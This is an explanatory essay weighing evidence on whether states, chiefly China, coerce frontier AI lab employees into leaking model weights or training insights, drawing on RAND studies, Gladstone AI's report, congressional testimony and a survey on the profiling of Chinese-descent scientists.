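# How plausible state coercion of frontier AI lab employees is

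## What coercion means here and what a state would be after

State coercion of AI lab employees is a government's use of threats against someone who works at a leading AI developer, or against their relatives, to obtain the company's secrets. Frontier labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most public discussion is about China and US labs, although Harris and Harris (2025), of Gladstone AI, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that other powers have probably penetrated the labs as well.

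American politicians now name coercion openly. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which announced the letters, lists "coercive tactics" alongside state-backed programmes and corporate infiltration. Two months later David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China combines hacking, human intelligence (getting secrets through people), academic collaboration and commercial investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Such lists do not estimate how much each method contributes, so a reader cannot tell whether threats against staff are a large or small part of the problem.

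An employee threatened in this way is a victim. Having parents in another country gives that country's government someone to threaten, but it isn't evidence of where the employee's loyalties lie. At the hearing that Magnier covered, some witnesses and lawmakers argued that broad measures against researchers of Chinese descent would weaken US security. John Yang, of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for narrowly targeted measures instead.

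### What the labs hold

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model performs well, but anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for that training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights. The thief would also escape any restrictions and monitoring the developer had placed on the model.

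Weights make up a single digital object, which helps a lab protect them. Most staff need to use the model but few need to read the file, so the lab can keep it on a handful of guarded servers behind an interface that returns answers but never the weights. The file is also large enough that copying it out of the building is conspicuous.

Algorithmic insights are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern the training run, such as a better architecture or way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run. An insight may be in code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of several dozen people at once, and many staff need it to do their jobs.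 It may also be short enough to pass on in speech. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND study said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. Researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed said a ten-minute conversation between experts could be enough. Speech is a plausible target for spying. An OpenAI engineer now faces charges of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

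Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain per year. At that average rate, an outsider who learned a full year of a lab's unpublished improvements could match a given result with about a third of the hardware. But some improvements are worth little, and rivals rediscover others within weeks.

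Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, with no further research, but only that one model, and a better one will probably overtake it. A stolen insight helps only with training later models, but it improves every one of them, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before its publication would have had no model to use right away, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each generation they trained.

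An employee under threat would have to get a large, guarded file past monitoring to take model weights, but may only need to explain an insight well to pass it on.

### Threats, offers and tricks

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening harm to them or to people they care about. RAND calls this extortion in its studies and counts physical, legal and financial harm, including harm to friends and family. The threat distinguishes coercion from other ways of getting a secret.

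Mara is an engineer at a frontier lab and an insider, meaning she has legitimate access to its systems and secrets. Her parents live in the country where she grew up, and that country's intelligence service wants the lab's new training method. An officer visits her parents, and soon afterwards Mara learns that her father's pension depends on whether she helps. If she hands over the method to protect his pension, the service has coerced her.

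Suppose instead that the service sends no officer, and a university in the same country offers Mara a professorship and a generous budget on the understanding that she brings her work with her. This is recruitment, which means getting someone to act through money, career offers, ideology or friendship, without a threat. China's Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008, aimed to entice scientists to bring their research to China, according to ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank. The practical test for telling an offer from a threat is whether Mara can refuse and be exactly as well off as before, which she can do with the professorship but not with the officer.

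She might also give the method away without deciding to. At a conference dinner, a friendly stranger she takes for a fellow researcher steers the conversation until she has explained most of the method. This is deception, and she may never learn it happened. The service could also bypass Mara and help someone already working for it win a job on her team, which RAND calls candidate placement. Or hackers could break into her laptop and read her notes without any employee's cooperation.

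Distillation has the least to do with coercion. It means training one model on another model's answers, which copies some of the second model's abilities without its weights. A company in Mara's home country could ask her lab's public model a very large number of questions and train on the replies. It would need nobody inside the lab, but it would not learn how the lab trained the model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes distillation as a well-established and often legitimate technique; the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 on the theft of US innovation. According to CSET's summary (2026), she set out to explain the threat of distillation by Chinese AI firms.

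An operation can combine these methods. Both RAND studies describe a favour that turns into a threat. Mara agrees to a paid call with a consultancy about trends in her field, which seems harmless. The next request is for one internal document, and she sends it. Her contact then tells her that she has committed a serious offence and that her employer will hear of it unless she continues. Recruitment under a false name has now become coercion. The contact created the leverage, so this works even if Mara has no relatives abroad. She may not know that a state is involved, since, as RAND points out, the people approaching her can pretend to be anyone.

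Cases that combine payment with threats are hard to count, because a court file might record the payments and the copied document but omit the threat that came between them. A fair rule is to call a case coercion if the secret would have stayed in the lab without the threat. The rule also covers unspoken threats, such as an official asking an employee about her father's health, provided she has good reason to expect harm if she refuses. It excludes an employee who fears such a visit but never receives one.

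### Five questions inside "how plausible"

The question of whether a particular state would coerce a particular lab employee, and whether the coercion would work, can be split into five uncertainties.

1. Does the state have leverage? It needs something it can credibly threaten, such as a relative within reach of its police, family property, or a damaging secret. An employee over whom a state holds usable leverage is an exposed employee.
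2. Would the state choose to use it? Officials may leave leverage idle because hacking is cheaper, or because they expect the employee to go straight to the FBI.
3. Would the employee comply? People under threat can also refuse, resign, stall, or ask their employer for help.
4. Could the employee deliver? Many staff cannot reach the weights, and few know the whole of a training method. An unwilling source can also leave out a detail that matters, and the recipient may find out only after an expensive failed training run.
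5. Would the attempt stay hidden for long enough? Discovery a week after the weights have gone comes too late. A source who is supposed to report new insights for two years has to go unnoticed for two years.

The overall likelihood is the product of the five, each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come out in the state's favour:

P(success) = P(leverage) × P(choice | leverage) × P(compliance | leverage, choice) × P(delivery | leverage, choice, compliance) × P(secrecy | all of the above)

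The vertical bar means "given". No factor can exceed 1, so the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. To use made-up numbers, if four factors are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.05, the product is about 3 per cent, and raising one of the high factors to 1 lifts it only to 3.6 per cent. Five factors of 0.6 each give about 8 per cent. So even if a state has enormous leverage over lab staff, the product will be small if, say, hardly any of them could get the weights out. RAND's experts used a similar idea when they scored how feasible each kind of attack was. Each score combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks.

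Using the average exposed employee's probability at each step of the formula gives an answer that is too low, which favours the sceptic. The factors are conditional, and states choose their targets. A service that threatens someone will presumably pick a person who has valuable access and whom it expects to give in. That person should be more likely than the average exposed employee to comply and to deliver what the service wants.

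Having more possible targets also raises the chance that coercion succeeds at least once. If it has a 3 per cent chance of working on each of twenty exposed employees, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 46 per cent. The cases would not be fully independent, because one employee who reports an approach puts the whole lab on guard, and a control that stops one person from copying the weights probably stops the other nineteen.

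Splitting the question also shows what each piece of evidence can support. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, discusses allegations that a suspected Chinese operative targeted the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. It cautions that an attempted intelligence operation is not, by itself, evidence that anyone stole technology. Similarly, a documented threat is evidence about leverage and choice, but it doesn't settle whether delivery followed. Even when a theft is documented, which is evidence about delivery, it may not reveal whether a threat was involved.

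Analysts who weigh these factors hold three views. Harris and Harris treat coercion as a leading route into the labs because, they argue, China's Ministry of State Security systematically pressures people through their family and financial ties to the mainland. Sceptics think it is a minor route because a state can get most of what it wants more easily by hacking, paying people or distilling the labs' models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a middle position, listing extortion as one of seven human routes that a lab has to guard against together.

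They disagree on four points. The first is whether a state that could hack, pay or copy has much reason to threaten anybody. The second is how many lab staff are exposed to coercion, and the third is how much any one of them can access. The fourth is how to interpret the public cases, since an employee whom a state has frightened into silence is unlikely to appear in one.

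## The view that coercion is a leading route

*America's Superintelligence Project*, published by Harris and Harris in April 2025, makes the fullest public case for this view, in about three pages. Harris and Harris are brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at the top labs, and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers say an unredacted version circulated inside the White House.

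Harris and Harris examined whether the United States could secure a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything. Coercion is one of many concerns they raise, along with sabotaged power equipment and compromised hardware. They call personnel security a major challenge but never rank it against hacking. They are included here because they describe pressure through family and money as routine and systematic, though they do not try to measure how much of China's theft it accounts for.

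### The argument step by step

The reasoning has five steps:

1. The labs hold, or will soon hold, technology of great military value.
2. Many of the people who build it have family, money or other ties in China.
3. Chinese intelligence routinely gets secrets by pressing people through ties of this kind.
4. The pressure starts with small penalties on relatives and can rise to imprisonment, and to intimidation of the employee abroad.
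5. So Americans should assume that China has already penetrated the labs.

Harris and Harris quote a former cyber intelligence operator who expects superintelligence to be effectively a weapon. Jeremie Harris calls it the decisive source of strategic advantage in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*. In the same interview, his brother Edouard says that superintelligence might give a country little advantage, because nobody yet knows how to control a system so much smarter than its makers. This doubt only slightly weakens the argument about espionage, since a government that merely believes in the advantage has reason enough to steal. Theft could also save money. Lab researchers told the brothers that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient. In the brothers' hypothetical example, a thief could then train for $1 billion a model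 that would otherwise cost $10 billion.

The evidence on staff with ties to China is thin. It consists of one quotation from a senior researcher at a leading US lab, who put the foreign-born share of frontier lab researchers at "well over 50%" and added that a pretty high portion of lab employees are Chinese nationals. The percentage covers everyone born outside the United States, and the researcher gave no number for Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris nonetheless write in their executive summary that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. That may well be right, but a reader who remembers only the 50 per cent will overestimate how many people the argument applies to.

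The most important claim behind this view is that Chinese intelligence routinely pressures people through family and money. Harris and Harris write that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, targets ethnic Chinese people as national policy at the highest level.

Their main illustration is a story from a former senior national security executive. A power cut in Oakland left one Berkeley dormitory without electricity and most of the campus without internet. The dormitory's resident assistant later told US counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students had panicked. The executive said the students had to check in at set times, and that if one missed a check-in, a mother's insulin might not arrive or a brother might not get permission to travel.

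If the story is accurate, the state monitors students abroad on a schedule and can punish their families through access to medicine and travel permits. Some of those students will go on to work at AI labs, where the state could threaten them using the means it already has. This is the most persuasive reading of the story, and it explains why people who accept it think coercion would take the state little effort.

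But the story passed through at least four parties before it was printed: the students, the resident assistant, the counterintelligence staff and the executive. The executive introduced the insulin and the travel permit with "maybe", so both may be hypothetical. The people in the story are students, and none of them passes on a secret. The executive calls them "operatives", which is an odd word for people who, as far as the story goes, only worried about their families.

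### The escalation playbook

Harris and Harris describe what they have been able to gather about how the pressure grows, citing intelligence professionals with direct experience of countering it. It typically begins with limits on the healthcare or careers of relatives in China. It can then rise to confiscation of the employee's assets, imprisonment or disappearance of relatives, and physical intimidation in the United States, where they say China has set up infrastructure for this purpose.

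For Mara, the engineer whose father's pension came under threat, the coercion might begin before anyone mentions her lab. The hospital postpones her father's appointment twice. Her cousin misses a promotion that had seemed certain. A polite official then asks her parents what their daughter is working on. If Mara gives them nothing, the authorities freeze the flat she owns in her home city, and later the police detain her father. Then a stranger approaches her outside her home in San Francisco.

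A graded approach has advantages for the state. The early penalties take almost no effort and look like ordinary bureaucracy, so Mara might have little to show the FBI even if she wanted to report them. Officials can also stop at whatever level works, so they don't have to decide at the start whether obtaining a training method justifies jailing a pensioner.

The existence of harsher steps suggests, though, that mild ones such as limiting a relative's healthcare often fail to produce secrets. The harsher steps are also more difficult to hide, because the disappearance of a prominent AI researcher's father might reach the newspapers. So the playbook is evidence that China has leverage and is willing to use it on some people, but it is much weaker evidence that a lab employee would comply. Harris and Harris give no figures for how often people do.

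### From pressure to penetration

In the last and boldest step of their argument, Harris and Harris conclude that Americans should assume the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret US labs know and has passed those secrets to its own AI companies. They say in a footnote that they have no specific information about which companies received them. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience told them that China has almost certainly penetrated all the labs, and severely. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which China acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely accessible to university students there. In their earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

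Even if all of this is true, it may not have involved coercion. A service can penetrate a lab by hacking its servers, placing a spy on its staff, paying an engineer or bugging a meeting room. The official who described the leaked Google research did not say, at least in the published text, how it left the company, and the former defence official did not say what share of the penetration came from threats.

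It also matters whether "assume" is a planning rule or an estimate. A lab can sensibly design its defences for the worst case without knowing how often that case has occurred. China's progress in AI doesn't settle the matter either, because a Chinese lab can advance quickly without theft. Harris and Harris themselves credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three new techniques that, by their account, made its computing more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them openly.

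### What stands behind the claims

Harris and Harris attribute nearly every claim specific to this argument to unnamed sources. The personnel pages quote or paraphrase five individuals: the lab researcher, the national security executive, the intelligence official, the defence official and an expert on background checks, whose one remark concerns gaps in criminal records. They also cite groups without giving their size, such as "intelligence professionals" and several former defence and intelligence officers. Harris and Harris draw on more than 100 interviews, but these cover everything from transformers to constitutional law, and a reader cannot tell how many interviewees had first-hand knowledge of threats against researchers. Some sources may also be relying on the same information, as two former officials would be if they had read the same classified briefing.

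There are good reasons for the anonymity, since former officials aren't allowed to disclose classified cases and lab employees who talk about security can lose their jobs. But the authors don't name any lab employee shown to have been coerced, and they don't describe one anonymously in the personnel pages either. The redactions probably don't hide such a case, since those in the personnel pages cover the executive's former workplace and a passage on what to do about researchers who fail vetting.

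The authors link to three public documents beside their claims about Chinese targeting, but none of them fills the gap. One is the indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets. Another is a survey of Chinese espionage since 2000 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The third is a news article about President Xi Jinping's call for ethnic Chinese to tell Beijing's story, which is a request for publicity rather than secrets.

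Press coverage did little to test this part of the argument. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the claims seemed outdated, but was responding to an allegation about technical vulnerabilities that could let someone steal weights. Greg Allen of CSIS, an outside expert Perrigo consulted, agreed that AI firms were badly outmatched, but he was talking about Chinese hackers.

Victims of coercion have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a named case should lower confidence in this view only somewhat. But it doesn't support the view either, since there would also be no named case if China had threatened no lab employee.

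### Who else holds it

The clearest other advocate is Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) names compromised insiders and cyber operations as the two main threats of direct theft. He writes that Chinese spies pressure Chinese nationals who do research abroad. He also argues that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, leaves Chinese researchers at US companies "little choice but to comply". On the day the paper appeared, he gave testimony titled *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) to the House committee on competition with China.

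The legal argument adds less than it seems to. A law can oblige Mara to cooperate, but she lives in San Francisco, where Chinese police cannot arrest her for refusing. The duty has force only if she plans to go back, or if officials can reach her parents or property. Article 7 gives officials a justification for applying pressure, but their ability to apply it still depends on the family and financial ties that Harris and Harris describe.

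Mahmood is not a fully independent source either, since he cites the Gladstone research for what lab insiders believe. He infers that researchers are probably Chinese nationals because they took their first degrees in China, which is a rough guide at best. One of his examples of how exposed the labs are is a former OpenAI researcher's warning that anyone there could be offered $100 million to join a Chinese lab, but this concerns recruitment rather than coercion. His one piece of evidence that Beijing is willing to restrict AI researchers is that DeepSeek's staff had to hand in their passports. However, those researchers live in China, where the state can pressure them directly instead of through relatives.

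Former officials offer broader support, but for a different claim. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats that have emerged since the 11 September 2001 attacks. The chairman, Rick Crawford, listed espionage among them and said that China and Russia had exploited American counterintelligence weaknesses, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Neither he nor his colleague Elise Stefanik mentioned threats against lab staff in their opening statements.

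Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told Congress that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, testified that counterterrorism had diverted resources from tracking China's efforts to embed spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, testified that spies now target many private companies and that AI would change how agencies detect human intelligence operations.

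Defense One quotes none of the three on coercion. McMaster's remark comes closest, because it is about people inside companies. But China doesn't need to coerce a spy it sends to apply for a job, because he already works for China.

The fourth witness, Seth Jones of CSIS, did write about intimidation. In his written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, he says that China's intelligence services intimidate members of the Chinese diaspora in the United States. He asks Congress for stronger laws against foreign agents who harass or surveil US residents, a tactic he says China and other governments often use. This supports the claim that China threatens people on American soil, and unlike much of the Gladstone evidence, it comes from a named source. But Jones does not say that the intimidation is a way of getting technology, or mention AI lab employees among its victims. A government may harass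 people abroad for another reason, such as to silence criticism.

Many former officials think insiders are a serious danger, but few have said publicly that threats are a main cause of it. At a June hearing, David Shedd, formerly of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called corporate America, professors and academic researchers "fair targets", according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). At a later hearing of the intelligence committee, Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, named insider compromise as one of three key threats to frontier labs, along with hacking and distillation. His example was the former Google engineer, who was secretly building a business in China.

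### Citizens of Chinese origin

Harris and Harris extend their argument to some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in mainland China. This is believable because an American passport protects its holder from deportation but doesn't protect relatives in China. A naturalised citizen whose parents live in Chengdu may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national whose whole family has moved to California.

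The brothers write in a footnote that public sources tend to say Chinese intelligence selects people by nationality, but that several former defence and intelligence officers were very clear that it gives priority to ethnicity. Being approached for this reason doesn't necessarily make someone easy to coerce, because ancestry alone, without relatives or property in China, gives Beijing nothing to threaten.

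The objection is that this kind of claim casts suspicion on millions of people. Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, urges Congress to reject policies that conflate Asian Americans, immigrants and diaspora communities with foreign governments. There are both moral and security reasons to listen to him. If Mara expects her employer to treat her as a suspect once she reports the visit to her parents, she will probably keep it to herself, and only the people coercing her will know about the problem.

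Harris and Harris say Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology for generations, and are invaluable to frontier AI today, and they expect this work to keep helping the United States compete. They think the danger comes from China's hold over people whose loved ones or assets are within its reach. They also admit that strict security would face constitutional obstacles and could lead a project to lose some of its best people, and they want the government to expand a programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreign talent.

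Even so, their remedies are severe. They describe vetting that covers family locations and travel history, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They would also let labs dismiss people based on background checks without being sued. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution, thought a secure national project would require compromises to American values, and he saw this as one reason not to build it. Feith proposes that labs look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties.

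The check on family locations fits Harris and Harris's argument better than the others they propose, and it does not rely on ethnicity. It would flag an engineer of any ancestry whose parents-in-law live in Shanghai, but not a fourth-generation Chinese American with no family or property in China.

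## The view that coercion is a minor route

This view has no advocate comparable to Harris and Harris. Those who come closest warn against overreacting to Chinese espionage. That is a different claim, because a government can overreact to a common threat as easily as to a rare one.

Hannas and Chang's essay for CSET, for example, deals partly with allegations about a personal relationship involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since left his post. Nvidia's board has said it has no reason to believe that company secrets leaked, and China denies the espionage. Even if investigators confirmed the allegations, the method would have been a relationship rather than a threat. Hannas and Chang accept that Chinese services have a documented history of seeking foreign technology, and they warn against both underreaction and overreaction. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage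 Become America's Own Goal*, argues that the affair could hurt the United States far more than China, but he is worried about new limits on chip exports, which have nothing to do with lab staff.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, comes closer to the subject but does not mention coercion. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, lists insider threats alongside hacking as ways for Chinese companies to acquire American AI secrets. She also asks Congress to consider removing legal barriers to intensive vetting and monitoring of staff, which she thinks any serious effort against insiders would need. This request suggests that she does not consider insiders a trivial danger.

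Those who urged caution at the House hearing in June 2026 took family pressure seriously. In the official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), John Yang agreed that the challenge from the Chinese Communist Party is real. He asked for immigration reform that would let researchers bring their relatives to America, out of reach of transnational repression (a state's intimidation of people beyond its borders). Representative Jill Tokuda objected to judging a person's "potential for coercion" by ethnicity, but offered no view on how often threats occur.

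So none of them argues that coercion adds little to the risk. But a sceptic can make that case from facts they report, and parts of it are quite strong.

### Less need to steal

Toner told the Senate that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative", and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances rested solely on theft. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are pursuing different kinds of progress from their American rivals because of Beijing's priorities and constraints on their industry. If a Chinese lab works mainly on making models cheap to run, an American secret about coordinating enormous training runs may be of little use to it. Officials would then have less reason to coerce anyone into revealing it.

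The premise is sound, and Harris and Harris concede much of it when they credit DeepSeek with its own discoveries. The conclusion is weaker, because a skilled lab also gains the most from a stolen insight. A team has to be able to carry out a training recipe to benefit from it, and one only a few months behind can use it the same week. Toner herself says that both legitimate and illegitimate factors help Chinese companies stay close behind American ones.

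David Shedd, who testified at the June hearing, takes nearly the opposite view of China's progress. In *Statement for the Record*, Shedd (2026) calls industrial espionage a key variable in the growth of China's economy from $1.3 trillion in 2001 to nearly $21 trillion in 2025. Growth on that scale has many causes, and he does not estimate how much of China's AI progress came from theft. Even a precise estimate would do little to show whether coercion is a minor route. If Chinese labs need American secrets less, every method of stealing them is worth less, including hacking and bribery, so we should expect less theft overall but not a smaller share of it from coercion.

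### Easier ways in

A better argument for the sceptic is that a state seldom needs to threaten anybody. Toner recounts that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. She does not mention an insider helping in either case. If Mara has explained her lab's new training method in a chat thread, a hacker can read the explanation without anyone threatening her parents.

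Distillation is another shortcut, though Toner stresses that nobody can use it to steal a whole model. Researchers who change employers also carry secrets away in their heads.

These routes support the sceptic's case because they can make coercion redundant even where it works. Suppose, using invented figures, that all the other routes together give a state a 70 per cent chance of getting a secret within a year, and that coercion independently has a 10 per cent chance. Adding coercion raises the total only to 73 per cent, because in most cases where coercion succeeded, the state would have got the secret anyway. Coercion could therefore happen and harm its victims while adding very little to what a lab loses.

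By the same arithmetic, the sceptic's argument weakens as a lab's security improves. If the lab secured its networks and vetted its staff so well that the other routes had only a 10 per cent chance, adding the same threat of coercion would raise the total from 10 to 19 per cent. Coercion would then account for almost half the risk, although nothing about it had changed. A lab that fixes its other weaknesses should therefore expect coercion to matter more.

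Shedd describes the Ministry of State Security as using all its methods "all at once". An agency of that size can send an officer to an employee's parents without taking its hackers off a lab. If he is right, easier alternatives would not stop the ministry from using threats, though they would still make the threats less important.

### People who don't need threatening

Some insiders will help for their own reasons. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had secretly been building a business in China. According to Toner, this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken large volumes of confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. A service that can find people like him has less need for people like Mara, who would be acting unwillingly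 and might do the job badly.

Tokuda told the hearing, citing US intelligence and the FBI, that Chinese agencies choose targets mainly for their access, clearance or expertise rather than their ethnicity, and that many known spies for China were not of Chinese descent. Her account contradicts the former officers who told Harris and Harris that ethnicity comes first. If she is right, the person a service most wants will often have no relatives in China to threaten, and the service will have to pay or persuade them instead.

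Shedd, answering her, agreed that China had recruited spies with no Chinese background, including some from the CIA, and did not believe it selected people strictly by ethnicity. But he said it applies access, coercion and incentives hardest where it has the most reach, which in his view means among Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals. His answer seems the most plausible of the three, because an intelligence service can start from the secret it wants, list the people who know it, and then look for whatever leverage it has over each of them.

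A state also can't choose who volunteers, what they have access to, or when they come forward. If only four people at a lab understand why a particular training run succeeded, and none of them can be bribed, a willing helper in another department is not much use. A supply of volunteers should make coercion rarer, but the cases that do occur may involve unusually valuable people.

### The employee who reports it

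A threat gives its victim a reason to look for help. Mara has done nothing wrong when the officer first visits her parents, so she can report him without incriminating herself, unlike an engineer who has taken a bribe. If she tells her employer or the FBI, the service may lose its officer and the lab will watch its other staff more closely. The service's risk of exposure grows with each employee it threatens. If it threatens five, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 83 per cent.

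Coercion may also work less well for extracting secrets than for silencing people, which was the purpose of most of the intimidation that witnesses described in June. Michael Lucci, whose organisation State Armor advises state governments on security, described threats to Texas lawmakers and to Chinese Americans who testified for bills that Beijing disliked. Someone who gives in to such a threat only has to stop talking, and Beijing can easily see whether they have. Mara would have to keep doing skilled, secret work for people she hates, among colleagues who might notice. Evidence that China can frighten a dissident into silence is therefore weak evidence that it can turn an engineer into a useful source.

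The line between the two is not always clear. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that China exploits family ties, business interests and immigration worries to make people support its positions, stop criticising it or pass along information. The last of these is espionage, but he was describing influence operations in communities and universities and gave no example from an AI lab. Szadziewski (2026), in *UHRP Written Statement for Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) Hearing*, written for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, lists researchers with dissidents and politicians among the people China targets in the United States. Given that grouping and his focus on human rights and free expression, the researchers may well be people whose work Beijing wants to suppress rather than steal.

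The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that an employee would report a threat. Lucci said state police officers had told him that they knew such intimidation was real when people described it to them, and thought a foreign state was probably behind it, but had never really trained to deal with it. Some states, including Utah and Texas, are now writing their own training. Defense One notes that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum technology.

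An employee can also report coercion to the lab, which may be getting better at handling such reports. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting former intelligence staff. A security officer who once ran sources should recognise what is happening to Mara faster than her manager would. But he cannot protect her father, and neither can the FBI, which has no power in her home city. If the service learns that she has talked, her family may suffer. Yang's proposal to let relatives immigrate therefore addresses coercion more directly than most of the proposed security measures, at least for families who want to move.

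### The cost of broad suspicion

Critics of tough measures most often argue that suspicion drives away the researchers on whom American labs depend. They usually begin with the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft committed for the Chinese government. Yang says in his written testimony that in 2020 a senior official directed all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring such cases, with no apparent reason to believe that every district had any. He cites a 2021 count by *MIT Technology Review*, which found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19 of 77 cases. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants in the department's press releases were of Asian descent.

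Several prosecutions of scientists failed. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was acquitted in 2021. The judge concluded that confusing rules about his work in China had misled him and that he had made no definite attempt to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. By then he had lost his job and visa, though the university later agreed to rehire him.

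In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of using a stolen password to download data about dams and of lying about a meeting with a Chinese official. She had told investigators that she last saw the official, a former classmate, in 2011, but the meeting was in 2012. Prosecutors dropped every charge, but her department still moved to fire her. In 2018 a federal board ruled that it should reinstate her.

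Andrew Lelling, who prosecuted China Initiative cases, conceded that the programme "lost its focus" (Stop AAPI Hate, 2025). The Justice Department has ended it, but Shedd wants to revive it. House appropriators advanced language for the 2026 budget that would effectively have revived it, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Congress 202*, and 82 organisations wrote to oppose the proposal.

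The best-known measure of the damage is a survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a non-profit organisation of Chinese Americans. In *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, Lee and Li (2021) listed 75,762 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty in science and engineering at 83 leading US universities. They emailed all 14,247 with Chinese surnames and an equal number of the others, chosen at random. Between May and July 2021 they received 1,949 valid responses (6.8 per cent). Of these respondents, 658 identified as Chinese, which meant Chinese descent regardless of citizenship, and 782 did not. Lee and Li excluded the other 509, who gave no ethnicity, from the comparisons.

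| | Chinese | Non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the US government racially profiled them | 42.2% | 8.6% |
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Fully supported all FBI investigations | 5.7% | 22.2% |
| Said FBI investigations or the China Initiative affected their plans to stay (foreign citizens only) | 42.1% | 7.1% |

The gaps between the two groups are too large to be explained by chance, but the low response rate could have distorted the percentages. People with a grievance had more reason to reply, but Lee and Li think fear kept many others from replying. Many recipients wrote to ask whether the survey was genuine, and some of Lee's Chinese colleagues said they would have suspected an FBI trap if they had not known her. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Also, respondents who said an investigation had affected their plans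 did not necessarily leave the country, and the survey covered universities at the height of the China Initiative rather than AI companies today.

Even if the figures are right and apply to the labs, they would only show that broad suspicion does a lot of harm, which is a reason to prefer narrow measures. They wouldn't show how likely coercion is. Hu's prosecution would have been equally unjust whether a state was threatening dozens of engineers or none. The failed cases do show that ties to China are a poor guide to who has committed a crime, but none of them depended on a claim that China had threatened the defendant, so they didn't test the coercion theory.

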